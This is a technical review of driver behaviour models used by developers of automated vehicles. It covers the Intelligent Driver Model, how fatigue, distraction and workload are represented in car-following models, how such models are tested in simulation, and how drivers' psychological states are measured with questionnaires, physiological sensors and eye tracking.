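# Driver behaviour models that include psychological state and interaction between road users, and how they are validated

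## What a driver model is and what automated vehicles use it for

A driver model is a set of rules or equations that predicts what a human driver would do in a given traffic situation. Traffic engineers have written such models since the 1950s, mostly to study congestion. Developers of automated vehicles now use them to forecast what nearby people will do, to fill simulated roads with traffic, and to set a driving standard that a vehicle must match.

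Suppose a car is joining a motorway from a slip road, and another car is level with it in the lane it has to enter. The motorway driver could speed up and go first, or fall back and leave room. What they do depends partly on the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and the length of slip road left, all of which a camera could record. It also depends on whether the motorway driver has looked, whether they interpret the other car's acceleration as a decision or a hesitation, and whether they feel like letting anyone in. A kinematic model is a driver model whose only inputs are positions, speeds and accelerations. Other models add some of the driver's psychological state, meaning anything within the driver that changes their behaviour when the traffic scene stays the same.

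### What counts as an interaction

The two drivers at the slip road are interacting because they want the same space at the same time and what each one does depends on the other. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) arrived at this definition in *Defining interactions* after finding that safety engineers, game theorists, sociologists and linguists all used the word "interaction" differently. They start from a space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two road users intend to occupy the same region of space in the near future. The two need not be on a collision course yet.

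Two road users are not interacting if only one of them adapts to the other. For example, if a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a car passes at constant speed, and the driver took no notice of the pedestrian, only the pedestrian has adapted. But if the driver saw the pedestrian, then held the speed and looked away to show that the car would not stop, Markkula and colleagues would count this as an interaction. The car and the pedestrian follow the same paths in both cases, so a researcher could not distinguish the cases from recorded positions alone.

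Researchers who work from recorded traffic mostly have to use a cruder method. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) adopts the same concept of interaction, but its detection method projects each vehicle along its lane at its current speed. It then keeps the merging and crossing pairs that would reach the shared space within one second of each other. This seems a sensible way to find candidates, though it does not measure what either driver noticed or wanted.

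### Prediction, simulated traffic and the behaviour reference

An automated vehicle on a slip road needs a driver model on board because it has to forecast what the car beside it will do. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a courteous driver who makes room at an on-ramp and a merging driver who understands the offer. They contrast this with simpler cases such as following a car, where perception leads more or less straight to action. At the on-ramp, each driver has to choose between yielding and passing by predicting what the other will do. The automated vehicle's forecast therefore depends on its own next move. If it slows down, the other driver is more likely to pass. The planning method in *Driving is a Game* (2025) combines prediction and planning for such situations instead of finishing the forecast before planning starts.

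Driver models also control the surrounding traffic when developers test automated vehicles in simulation, which they do largely because road testing would take too many kilometres. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate based on fatal accidents in Germany. To show at the 5% significance level that an automated vehicle is about twice as good as human-driven ones, a developer would have to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres, which is impossible before a launch. Kilometres are much easier to accumulate in simulation, but the results are useful only if the simulated people behave like real ones.

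The remaining use of a driver model is as a behaviour reference, a standard for an automated vehicle's performance. The model represents a careful and competent human driver. The model and the vehicle go through the same simulated emergencies, and the vehicle should avoid any crash that the model avoids. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already contains such reference models.

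Whether a driver model is good depends on which of these uses it serves. Simulated traffic should include drivers who are distracted or misjudge gaps, since an automated vehicle will meet many of them, but a behaviour reference should exclude them so that the standard doesn't fall to that of a poor driver.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The best-known kinematic model is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented in 2000. It describes one car following another in a single lane and outputs the follower's acceleration:

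$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The quantity $s^*$ is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment:

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

(The original has one further term in the desired gap, which the paper sets to zero.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | the follower's speed | 20 m/s |
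| $v_0$ | the speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| $s$ | actual gap, bumper to bumper | 40 m |
| $\Delta v$ | the follower's speed minus the leader's | 0 m/s |
| $T$ | time headway the driver keeps to the car in front | 1.5 s |
| $s_0$ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | exponent that sets how acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

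The first two terms in the bracket describe a driver on a free road, who accelerates less as the car approaches the desired speed. The last term reduces the acceleration further, and it grows as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired gap. In the example, the two cars have equal speeds, so the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m. The speed term is (20/30)⁴, about 0.20, and the gap term is (32/40)², or 0.64. The bracket is therefore 1 − 0.20 − 0.64 = 0.16, and the follower accelerates at about 0.16 m/s². If the leader holds 20 m/s, the gap will settle at roughly 36 m.

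Comfortable braking did not affect that example because it matters only when the speeds differ. If the leader were 2 m/s slower, the desired gap would increase to about 48 m and the follower would brake at about 0.66 m/s². The same term makes the simulated driver brake harder than strictly necessary when the situation would otherwise require more than comfortable braking. Treiber and colleagues consider the absence of collisions an advantage of their model.

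The model works well for its original purpose. Simulations of stretches of German motorway up to 13 km long used only the flows and speeds measured by detectors at the two ends, leaving out data from as many as eight detectors in between. They still reproduced the observed kinds of jam qualitatively, including stop-and-go waves and congestion stuck at a bottleneck, with only one parameter, the time headway, varied along the road. A theory of the driver's mind seems unlikely to add much for routine following or for the behaviour of traffic as a whole.

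With the numbers from the table, an IDM driver on the motorway beside the slip road keeps accelerating at 0.16 m/s² while another car prepares to join, because the equation doesn't include cars in other lanes. When the joining car moves across at the same speed and leaves a gap of 15 m, the model's output changes at once to braking at about 3.7 m/s². A person would probably have seen the merge coming and sped up or slowed down earlier.

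The equation leaves out several things that drivers commonly do at slip roads. The modelled driver always responds to the current gap and speed difference, so they never react late because they glanced at a mirror or a phone. They cannot bluff by closing the gap to discourage the other car while being ready to give way. They also cannot ease off out of courtesy to someone who is still in the next lane, because they respond only to the car in front.

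Engineers can correct some of this with MOBIL, a lane-changing rule often used with the IDM. It makes a driver weigh the benefit of changing lanes against the braking it would force on the car behind. That is a sort of regard for others, but it applies only when the driver is deciding whether to change lanes, and it includes no belief about what the other driver intends.

The gaps also appear in *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which ran eight-second simulations of difficult urban and other traffic scenes with different models controlling the surrounding cars. On a measure of how varied the cars' paths were, the recorded traffic scored 0.988, the IDM traffic 0.841 and the paper's own machine-learned traffic 0.987. IDM cars never left the road and seldom hit one another, but they were involved in collisions with the vehicle under test in 2.33% of cases, against 1.45% for the learned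 traffic. The paper attributes this difference to the IDM reacting only to the car directly ahead. A model that avoids collisions in a single lane will therefore not necessarily avoid them at a junction. Path variety is also a fairly weak test of how human-like a model is, because it measures the paths people drive and not why they drive them.

### Which part of driving a model covers

Driving ranges from planning a route to pressing a pedal, and few models cover all of it. The task is usually divided into three levels, which the psychologist Michon proposed in 1971 and *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations* (Schaap, 2012) describes with examples. At the strategic level, a driver chooses the destination, the route and the overall aim of the trip, such as hurrying. At the tactical level, the driver manoeuvres among other road users, which includes turning, changing lanes and keeping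 a distance. At the operational level, the driver controls the vehicle directly with the steering wheel and pedals. Drivers may make strategic choices before the trip begins, whereas tactical choices unfold over seconds.

Normally each level shapes the one below. A driver who is late (strategic) accepts a tighter gap (tactical) and presses the accelerator harder (operational). Michon later added that lower levels can also influence higher ones, as when a blocked road forces a new route or a skid makes the driver forget the route.

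Most of what happens at the slip road is tactical, and so are most of the interactions that matter for automated vehicles. The IDM covers one tactical subtask, keeping a distance, and reduces everything above it to a fixed desired speed and headway. The labels vary a little between papers. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) applies the same three labels within a single lane change and uses "operational" to mean checking whether the change is safe.

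### Mechanistic and data-driven models

The IDM is also a mechanistic model, because its equations express an idea of how driving works and each parameter has a meaning that can be checked on the road. (Michon used "mechanistic" more narrowly, for models that leave out the driver's motives. In the wider sense, a model of attention or belief can also be mechanistic.) A data-driven model starts from recordings. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a developer collects many pairs of traffic situations and human actions, and trains a neural network to match the human actions as closely as possible.

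This distinction is separate from the one between kinematic and psychological models. For example, a neural network whose only inputs are past positions and speeds is data-driven but still kinematic, even if its output is realistic.

Data-driven models tend to match the variety of human driving better, but they are weak in situations unlike their training data, such as emergencies, which are rare in recordings. With a mechanistic model, an engineer can represent a particular kind of driver, say one who keeps a long headway and brakes weakly, and know what has changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) also reviews hybrids that build the IDM or a similar equation into a neural network. In car-following, these hybrids have outperformed both the equations and the neural networks alone, particularly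 where data were scarce.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a model's prediction with a recording. A researcher might give the model a few seconds of recorded motorway traffic, have it predict the next few, and measure how far the predicted path lies from the real one. Nobody in the recording reacts to the model. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, other road users react to it, and errors can build up. A small early mistake may put the car somewhere no recorded driver was, and the model must then choose its next action from that position.

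The same distinction applies to tests of the automated vehicle itself, though some tests fall between the two. nuPlan, a benchmark for the planning software of automated vehicles, can let the vehicle under test move freely while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. At the slip road, a neighbouring car would then speed up or fall back exactly as it did in the recording, even if the merging car had stopped. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, therefore also offers reactive traffic, in which the IDM controls the other cars' speed. It leaves pedestrians and cyclists on replay, on the grounds that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

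The benchmark also uses the IDM as a simple baseline for the vehicle under test (*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023). The benchmark can therefore score one IDM driver in traffic made up of other IDM drivers, a closed-loop test that hardly resembles an encounter with an unpredictable human.

The choice of driver model changes the results. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM traffic with learned drivers. Planners scored lower, some by more than others, and their ranking changed, so the IDM traffic had been inflating their scores. The 2026 paper adds that some of the benchmark's scoring rules compare the vehicle with what the human driver did in the recording, and so penalise a planner for driving differently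 even when it drives well. The learned drivers make the recorded path harder to follow, so part of the fall in scores probably comes from the scoring rather than the simulated drivers.

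## Psychological state: what the term covers and how it enters a model

To simulate a driver who is tired, angry or on the phone, a modeller has to decide how long the state lasts and which part of the model it changes.

### Traits, conditions and momentary variables

Traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance last for years, so a modeller can reasonably give a simulated driver one fixed value for each for the whole trip. Fatigue, alcohol intoxication, anger and a heavy workload last from minutes to hours and can begin during a trip. Momentary variables, such as where the driver is looking and what they expect the other car to do, can change within a second.

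Similar words sometimes refer to states that last for different lengths of time. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) treats inattentiveness as a lasting disposition and distraction as a state that ends when its source is gone. A driver who hardly ever checks the mirrors and one who missed a single check because a child shouted would behave alike at the slip road, but probably not at the next junction.

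Conditions such as alcohol and fatigue can also alter what a driver notices and how they choose to drive. Saifuzzaman (2016), in *Incorporating risk taking and driver errors in car-following models*, cites a literature review finding that alcohol impairs visual search and hazard perception even below a legal limit of 0.08 g per 100 ml of blood. Drunk drivers also tend to go faster and follow dangerously, so a cautious person may drive like an aggressive one while drunk. Tired drivers often lengthen their headway instead.

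Driving style and skill are also different from psychological state. Style is the pattern of choices a person usually makes, such as following closely, and skill is what the person is able to do, such as judging how fast a gap is closing. Neither changes much over a few hours, but a skilled driver with a calm style can still be in a poor state after six hours at the wheel.

Models can easily confuse competence with a taste for risk. Saifuzzaman assumes that a driver's capability is inversely proportional to their preferred headway, partly because experienced drivers follow more closely than novices. But the thesis also cites research in which sensation seekers followed more closely than sensation avoiders. A preferred headway of 1.0 s could therefore reflect either competence or a taste for risk, and a model that uses a single number for both would treat a reckless novice as an expert.

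### Four ways to represent a state

In the IDM example, a state's effect depends on where it enters the equation. The driver follows at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m and accelerates at 0.16 m/s². If a more aggressive driver prefers a headway of 1.0 s instead of 1.5 s, the desired gap falls from 32 m to 22 m and the acceleration rises to about 0.50 m/s².

Now suppose the preferred headway stays at 1.5 s, but the driver looks away for 2 s and holds 20 m/s while the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s². When the driver looks up, the leader is doing 12 m/s and the gap is 32 m. The desired gap grows with the closing speed and is now about 97 m, so the model calculates braking of about 8.4 m/s². This is slightly more than the 8 m/s² that *A generic multi-level framework for microscopic traffic simulation* (van Lint and Calvert, 2018) takes as a car's maximum braking. An IDM driver who had watched throughout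 would be braking at about 3 m/s² by then. The difference comes from acting on old information, since both drivers have the same preferences.

A modeller can represent an aggressive driver by changing a parameter. The modeller picks a value for each driver, or draws one from a distribution, and keeps it fixed. This approach suits traits and is easy to fit to data. Van Lint and Calvert point out that it can describe differences between drivers but cannot explain why the same driver follows closely at one moment and hangs back at another. Recorded driving varies widely, both between drivers and for the same driver over time.

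A dynamic latent variable changes during the drive, and researchers have to infer it because they cannot observe it directly. Workload is a common choice. The model recalculates workload at every time step from the traffic and whatever else the driver is doing, and the result alters the reaction time or the preferred headway. This requires extra equations for how the state rises and falls, with parameters that all need values.

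A discrete mode describes the two-second glance better. The driver is either attentive and follows the IDM, or inattentive and holds the current speed. Yang and Peng proposed such a model in 2010. Saifuzzaman objects that distracted drivers still react to changes on the road, only later. That seems right for a phone conversation, when the driver may be looking straight ahead, but a switch between modes is a fair description when the driver's eyes are off the road.

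Finally, a neural network can learn a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the last few seconds of someone's driving and helps to predict what they do next. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. The network may capture habits that engineers have no name for, but a number associated with hesitant driving could equally reflect a wet road or a heavy load. The approach does fit the situation of an automated vehicle, which, as Rahmani and colleagues note, has no access to other people's intentions and has to infer them from movement, context and traffic rules.

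A single model can use several of these representations. For example, the enhanced human driver model in *Modeling the Imperfect Driver* extends the IDM with driving errors, several types of distraction, and reaction times that depend on the situation.

### Fuller's task-capability interface

Most attempts to put workload into car-following models start from the task-capability interface, a theory by the psychologist Ray Fuller. It compares what the driving task demands with what the driver can manage at that moment. Demand depends on the road, the visibility, the vehicle, its speed and its position relative to other road users. Capability depends on training, experience, eyesight and reaction time, and conditions such as fatigue reduce it. The driver stays in control while capability exceeds demand and may lose control when it doesn't.

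Drivers can regulate the difficulty of driving. They slow down in fog, and they may speed up on an empty straight road because the task has become boring. Fuller first assumed that drivers return to a constant level of difficulty, and later allowed their target level to shift. Drivers act on the margin they perceive between their capability and the demands of the task. The real margin is typically smaller because people overestimate their capability and underestimate the demand.

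Saifuzzaman turned this theory into a formula for task difficulty:

$$TD = \left(\frac{vT}{(1-r)\,s}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $v$, $T$ and $s$ are the speed, preferred headway and gap from the IDM, $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the driver is to difficulty, and $r$ is the risk the driver perceives from their own impairment. The model multiplies the IDM's desired gap by $TD$. In the running example, with $\gamma$ set to 1, an unimpaired driver ($r = 0$) has a $TD$ of 0.75, which shrinks the desired gap from 32 m to 24 m, and the car accelerates at about 0.44 m/s². If a phone call raises $r$ to 0.4, $TD$ becomes 1.25, the desired gap becomes 40 m, and the driver brakes gently at about 0.2 m/s². The formula therefore changes normal driving as well as impaired driving, so a researcher cannot add it to an already fitted IDM without refitting the model.

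When $r$ is zero, the driver may be unimpaired, or may be impaired and feel no extra risk. Saifuzzaman distinguishes the two cases by adding a delay to the impaired driver's reaction time. A meta-analysis of 33 studies put the delay at 0.25 s for phone-related distraction. *Interactive Inference* (2025) cites a similar figure, 0.31 s, for drivers using a speech-based email system. In the extended model, a driver who reacts late and feels no need to compensate can crash.

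In Saifuzzaman's simulator experiment, young drivers on the phone drove more slowly and left longer gaps, but their speed and spacing also varied more. The longer gaps may be deliberate compensation or a by-product of the distraction. They do not seem to fully offset the danger, since the thesis cites studies in which phone use was associated with about four times the accident risk.

Van Lint and Calvert follow the chain from workload to error in more detail. They simulated traffic passing an accident on the opposite carriageway. Following another car at a headway of more than 3 s takes up half of a typical driver's capacity in their model, and staring at the accident takes up another 80%. The total is 1.3 times what the driver has. Awareness then drops from 1 to about 0.79, and the model uses the shortfall of 0.21 in two places:

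- The driver misjudges gaps and speed differences by 21%. A gap of 70 m looks like 85 m to someone who tends to overestimate, and like 55 m to someone who tends to underestimate.
- The reaction time grows by 0.21 times a maximum of 2 s, or about 0.4 s.

Drivers in the model can also respond as Fuller expects, by lowering their desired speed or lengthening their headway. Van Lint and Calvert acknowledge that the shapes of these curves and the numbers in them are arbitrary. They wanted to find out whether the mechanism gives plausible traffic, which is a much weaker test than comparing it with real drivers.

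### A workload model against data

Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, did make that comparison. The data came from 32 people who drove behind other cars in a simulator, once normally and once while talking on a handheld phone. Kashifi fitted the model to 22 of them and kept the other ten for validation, then also tested it on recordings from a motorway in California.

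The model calculates three accelerations, for free driving, for following and for adapting to an overloaded state, and applies the lowest. The adaptation mode uses this expression:

$$a\left[1-\frac{1}{1-r}\left(\frac{vT}{s}\right)^{\gamma}\right]$$

It looks much like Saifuzzaman's formula, but $r$ now stands for a trait, the driver's general sensitivity to risk, instead of a passing condition.

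| Driving data | Error in gap without adaptation mode | Error with adaptation mode | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no phone | 3.63 m | 2.63 m | 28% |
| Simulator, phone conversation | 3.21 m | 2.32 m | 28% |
| California motorway | 5.32 m | 4.81 m | 10% |

Some individual results look as the theory predicts. One driver stayed in the following mode throughout the normal drive, then moved into the adaptation mode during the call and left a longer gap, which the simpler model did not reproduce.

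The averages are less convincing as evidence about distraction, because the improvement is the same with and without the phone. The equations don't include the call, and they define workload as speed times preferred headway divided by gap. In the running example, a driver with the average risk sensitivity of 0.6 and the most common $\gamma$ of 3 would already be in the adaptation mode with no phone in the car. Kashifi fitted the normal and distracted drives separately, and the average risk sensitivity hardly changed between them (0.59 and 0.60), while the average preferred headway rose from 1.29 s to 1.55 s. The model thus represents the phone call largely as a preference for longer headways. The adaptation mode also adds two parameters, and some of the better fit may come from that flexibility.

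In *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, fitting 800 variants of the IDM to 109 recorded trajectories from the United States, Germany and Japan. In the best-performing family of models, including van Lint and Calvert's workload-dependent misjudgements cut the fitting error by 34% but added ten parameters. In simulation, most of the 800 variants produced at least 100,000 rear-end collisions per 100 million km, about 10,000 times the rate on Italian motorways.

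These models also derived workload from headway alone, since the recordings included no data from inside the cars. The 34% figure shows that letting perception errors vary with headway helps, but not that the drivers were overloaded.

Models have usually represented emotion in the same way. *Modeling Task Capability in Full Velocity Differential Model* (2019) assumes that anger, fear, panic and drug use impair attention and so reduce what the driver can handle. This is plausible for panic but doubtful for anger, because an angry driver may be watching the other car closely and closing the gap on purpose.

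### Three reasons for not making room

Suppose the driver on the motorway holds 20 m/s and makes no room for the car on the slip road. The driver may be reading a message and not know the car is there, may have seen it and be determined not to let it in, or may be willing to make room but expect the other driver to fall back. The speed and position so far are identical in all three cases, and what happens next depends on the merging car.

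| Reason for holding speed | If the merging car moves across | If the merging car falls back |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | No response until the driver looks up, then hard braking | Holds speed |
| Hostility | Speeds up to close the gap | Holds speed |
| Belief that the other will yield | Eases off as soon as the belief proves wrong | Holds speed |

When the merging car falls back, the three drivers remain indistinguishable throughout the recording, so more recordings of this kind would not help to tell them apart.

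Yoo and Langari's lane-changing model has a milder version of this problem, because it uses one parameter for both aggressiveness and inattentiveness. They accept that the two differ but argue that they can look alike, as when one driver tailgates on purpose and another drifts too close without noticing. A single parameter may be good enough for counting how often simulated drivers crash or nearly crash. Yoo and Langari checked their model in this way, by comparing it qualitatively with the proportions of crashes and near-crashes in a study of everyday driving. But a single parameter fails at the slip road, where flashing the headlights might alert a distracted driver and provoke a hostile one.

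A model fitted to trajectories alone can still learn how often drivers brake late, speed up or ease off when a merging car moves across, if the recordings include enough of these cases. A longer history may help it predict which response a particular driver will make, since a car that has been wandering in its lane is more likely to have a distracted driver. Those frequencies might be all a developer needs to forecast traffic that resembles the recordings.

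A problem arises when an automated vehicle merges in a way that people in the recordings did not, such as by creeping towards the lane and waiting for a reaction. A willing driver would probably respond and a distracted one would not, so the right forecast depends on how many drivers of each kind there are. Different mixtures can fit the recordings equally well. Van Lint and Calvert found a similar problem in their simulations, where several different mental mechanisms produced the same visible congestion.

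Coarser data, such as hourly vehicle counts, provide even less information about drivers. In *Modeling Driver Behavior in Road Traffic Simulation*, Mecheva, Furnadzhiev and Kakanakov (2022) list mood, fatigue and distraction among the things that driver models cover. They fitted car-following models to hourly counts from Plovdiv, Bulgaria. In nearly all of their more than 7,000 simulations, changing the headway or the minimum gap made no difference to how well the counts matched. Such counts therefore cannot show how closely people follow, let alone their mood.

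To tell the three drivers apart, a researcher needs either a recording of where they were looking or an experiment that deliberately varies how the merging car behaves. Punzo and colleagues call for open datasets that record both what happens inside the car and the traffic around it.

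## How a driver's psychological state is measured or inferred

To find out whether a driver was distracted, hostile or expecting another car to yield, researchers can question the driver, attach sensors to them, track their eyes, or infer their state from how their car moved. Each method produces a number with a label such as "stress" or "workload", but the label may be wrong. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure.

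### Questionnaires

The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) is probably the most widely used questionnaire in driver research. *Impulsive and Self-Regulatory Processes in Risky Driving Among Young People* used a 27-item version, in which drivers rated how often in the past 12 months they had done things like ignoring a motorway speed limit or misreading the signs at a roundabout. The answers give separate scores for violations, which are mostly deliberate, and for errors and lapses, which are unintentional.

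Researchers have often checked the DBQ against accidents. Pooling dozens of samples, de Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, found that violations correlated at 0.13 with the accidents drivers reported, and errors at 0.09. They argue that such correlations have to be small because accidents are rare. In their simulation, if the average driver has $m$ accidents in the survey period, even a perfect measure of accident risk cannot correlate with accident counts at more than

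$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+1}}$$

Over three years, drivers typically report about 0.5 accidents each, which puts the ceiling at 0.58.

Critics think that even the small correlations between Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) scores and self-reported accidents are mostly an artefact, and they seem to have the better argument. The same person reports both the behaviour and the accidents, so someone who wants to look like a good driver will understate both. *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* puts the true correlation between violations and accidents below 0.07. In *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, which covers four samples of private and professional drivers, the DBQ predicted the accidents that drivers reported but not the crashes on record. The recorded crashes were more frequent than the reported ones, so rarity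 can't explain why the DBQ failed to predict them.

A driver model has to reproduce driving rather than accident histories. De Winter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between violation scores and recorded speed, so the scores accounted for about 6% of the variance in speed. Error scores had almost no relation to speed.

Questionnaires about driving style do similarly well. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 German drivers rate 57 statements, most of them from the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, and then drive an instrumented car on rural roads. The scores correlated modestly with the recorded driving, mainly with how hard and how abruptly people accelerated. In *The relation between self-reported driving style and driving behaviour*, Hooft van Huysduynen, Terken and Eggen (2018) also found modest correlations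 when 88 people drove a simulator for half an hour. Hooft van Huysduynen and colleagues recommend the inventory for screening participants with different styles. That seems about right, since it could help a researcher recruit a varied group but not set one driver's preferred headway.

The social value orientation slider uses choices instead of self-descriptions. In six items, the respondent chooses how to divide money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The result is an angle:

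$$\theta=\arctan\left(\frac{\bar{o}-50}{\bar{s}-50}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{o}$ are the average amounts for self and other. Someone who averages 85 for each scores 45°, while someone who averages 100 for themselves and 50 for the stranger scores 0°. Some driver models use this angle as the weight a driver gives to others. It may not carry over to the road, since a person who shares money generously at a desk may still refuse to let a car in when late for work.

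Other scales measure the driver's condition at a particular time. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, drivers rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The NASA Task Load Index measures workload with six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Drivers give these ratings either during the drive, which interrupts it, or afterwards from memory.

A driver's psychological state can also change quickly. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) sent participants up to four short surveys a day for a week before a simulator session. Stable differences between people accounted for 39% of the variation in stress and only 15% of the variation in sleep quality. The rest came from changes within each person and noise in the answers. A stress rating from the day someone signs up for a study is therefore a poor guide to their stress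 on the day they drive.

### Heart, skin and brain

Sensors can record a driver's physical responses throughout a drive without interrupting it. Under stress, heart rate tends to rise, the time between heartbeats tends to vary less, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better.

Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring*, recorded these signals, along with breathing and skin temperature, from 31 people in a driving simulator. Participants first drove freely, then met stressors such as a crash or a delivery van that kept stopping, then had a calm recovery period. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the stressor phase from free driving and always tested it on a person whose data it had not been trained on. The scores below give the probability that the classifier ranks a random moment from the stressor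 phase above a random moment from free driving, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Baseline for each driver's readings | Stressor phase vs free driving | Recovery vs free driving | Just after a stressor vs other moments in the stressor phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute of free driving | 0.768 | 0.803 | 0.587 |
| Separate practice drive | 0.610 | 0.583 | 0.554 |
| Free driving and stressor phase together | 0.665 | 0.634 | 0.661 |

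Most earlier studies used something like the baseline in the top row. Its score of 0.768 is misleading, because with that baseline the classifier also rated the recovery period, in which nothing stressful happened, as more stressful than the stressor phase. It was largely detecting how long the person had been driving. For example, skin under an electrode slowly absorbs moisture, which changes its conductance whatever the driver feels.

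The comparison in the last column avoids most of this drift because both kinds of moment come from the same phase. The best score in that column is 0.661, and it needs a baseline from the whole stressor phase, which a car would not have until the drive was over. The delivery van and the crash produced clear responses, but sudden braking by the car ahead did not, even though it is much more like the events that matter in interactions.

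Avramidis and colleagues labelled the data using events on the road rather than drivers' reports of their feelings. If a driver's heart raced after a stressor, the study can't be used to tell whether the cause was fear, annoyance or the effort of steering. A driver model has to separate these causes because frightened and angry drivers may respond in opposite ways.

Heart rate variability may also depend more on who the person is than on their state at the time. In a week of recordings by Hakiminejad and colleagues, differences between people accounted for 82% of its variation. Those readings were taken only during sleep, so they do not show how stable the measure is while driving, but they suggest that a reading means little without a baseline from the same person.

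Mental workload seems especially hard to detect in people whose data the model has not seen. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) describes tests of wearable sensors on such people, in settings other than driving. Average accuracy was 71% on a dataset of stress and exercise, 63% on one about exams and 50% on one about cognitive load.

Brain recordings have the same difficulty. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Hakiminejad and colleagues show oxygen rising during a memory task, but for only one participant. In *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (2026), a neural network that classified workload from fNIRS did substantially worse on people outside its training data. Electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through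 electrodes on the scalp, is common in laboratories but awkward to use in a car.

### Eyes and reaction tests

An eye tracker, worn as glasses or mounted on the dashboard, records the driver's gaze many times a second. Software then groups the readings into fixations, which are periods when the eye rests on roughly one spot. Hakiminejad and colleagues counted a fixation when gaze stayed within 1° for at least 200 ms.

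In a simulator study by Hakiminejad and colleagues, the car drove itself until it asked the driver to take over, either for an unexpected pedestrian or at a crash scene. Meanwhile, the driver had a phone conversation, did a memory task or did nothing else. Fixations were shorter during conversation than with no other task (p = 0.003 for the pedestrian event). The researchers interpret both these shorter fixations and the longer fixations during the memory task as signs of mental demand. If both interpretations are right, nobody can determine a driver's workload from fixation length without knowing what else the driver is doing.

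Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) draws on a theory in which drivers are attentive as long as they take in enough information for the situation. A driver can therefore look away from an empty road without being distracted. A driver absorbed in a phone call can also look straight at a merging car without noticing it. A glance towards the slip road shows that the driver could have seen the car, but not that they noticed it or what they plan to do.

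Head tracking needs only an ordinary camera, but it misses glances that drivers make with their eyes alone. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they respond much more to light, so driving out of a tunnel can hide the effect.

The detection response task measures spare mental capacity. Every three to five seconds, a small light comes on near the edge of the driver's view or a device vibrates against their skin, and they press a button strapped to a finger. Researchers usually count a press as a response if it comes between 0.1 and 2.5 s after the signal. Slow or missing responses suggest that driving, or something else, is using up the driver's capacity. However, the task itself takes some capacity, and drivers may neglect the button to protect their driving. They may also miss the light because they are looking elsewhere.

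### Combined instruments and new drivers

Combining signals might make up for the weaknesses of each. Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues tried this on public highways (*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, 2026). Four men supervised a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed, while a wristband recorded their pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and wrist movement. A neural network classified the driver's awareness in each 30-second stretch into one of four levels.

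Models trained on a single driver were right 92.68% of the time for that driver. Models trained on three of the men and tested on the fourth were right between 45% and 58% of the time, compared with about a third for always choosing the most common level. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues conclude that monitoring systems should adapt to each driver.

The 92.68% score is probably too high. A new 30-second stretch began every three seconds, so neighbouring stretches shared 27 seconds of data, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. The network could therefore score well on test stretches that were nearly identical to ones used in training. The researchers also controlled whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and the wristband recorded movement, so the network may have detected hand position more than awareness. Training on one day's drive and testing on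 another day's would avoid the overlap, but each man took part in only one session.

Hakiminejad and colleagues measured 38 participants in a driving simulator with eye tracking, fNIRS and workload ratings. Participants could also wear a wristband and answer surveys during the week before. Drivers took longest to retake control when a pedestrian appeared during a phone conversation, but within each event, the differences between conversation, memory task and no task were not statistically significant. The only significant differences were between the pedestrian event and the crash event. The pedestrian always came first, so practice could explain these differences. The researchers did not test whether a week of stress and sleep data predicts how someone drives, which is the main reason for collecting it.

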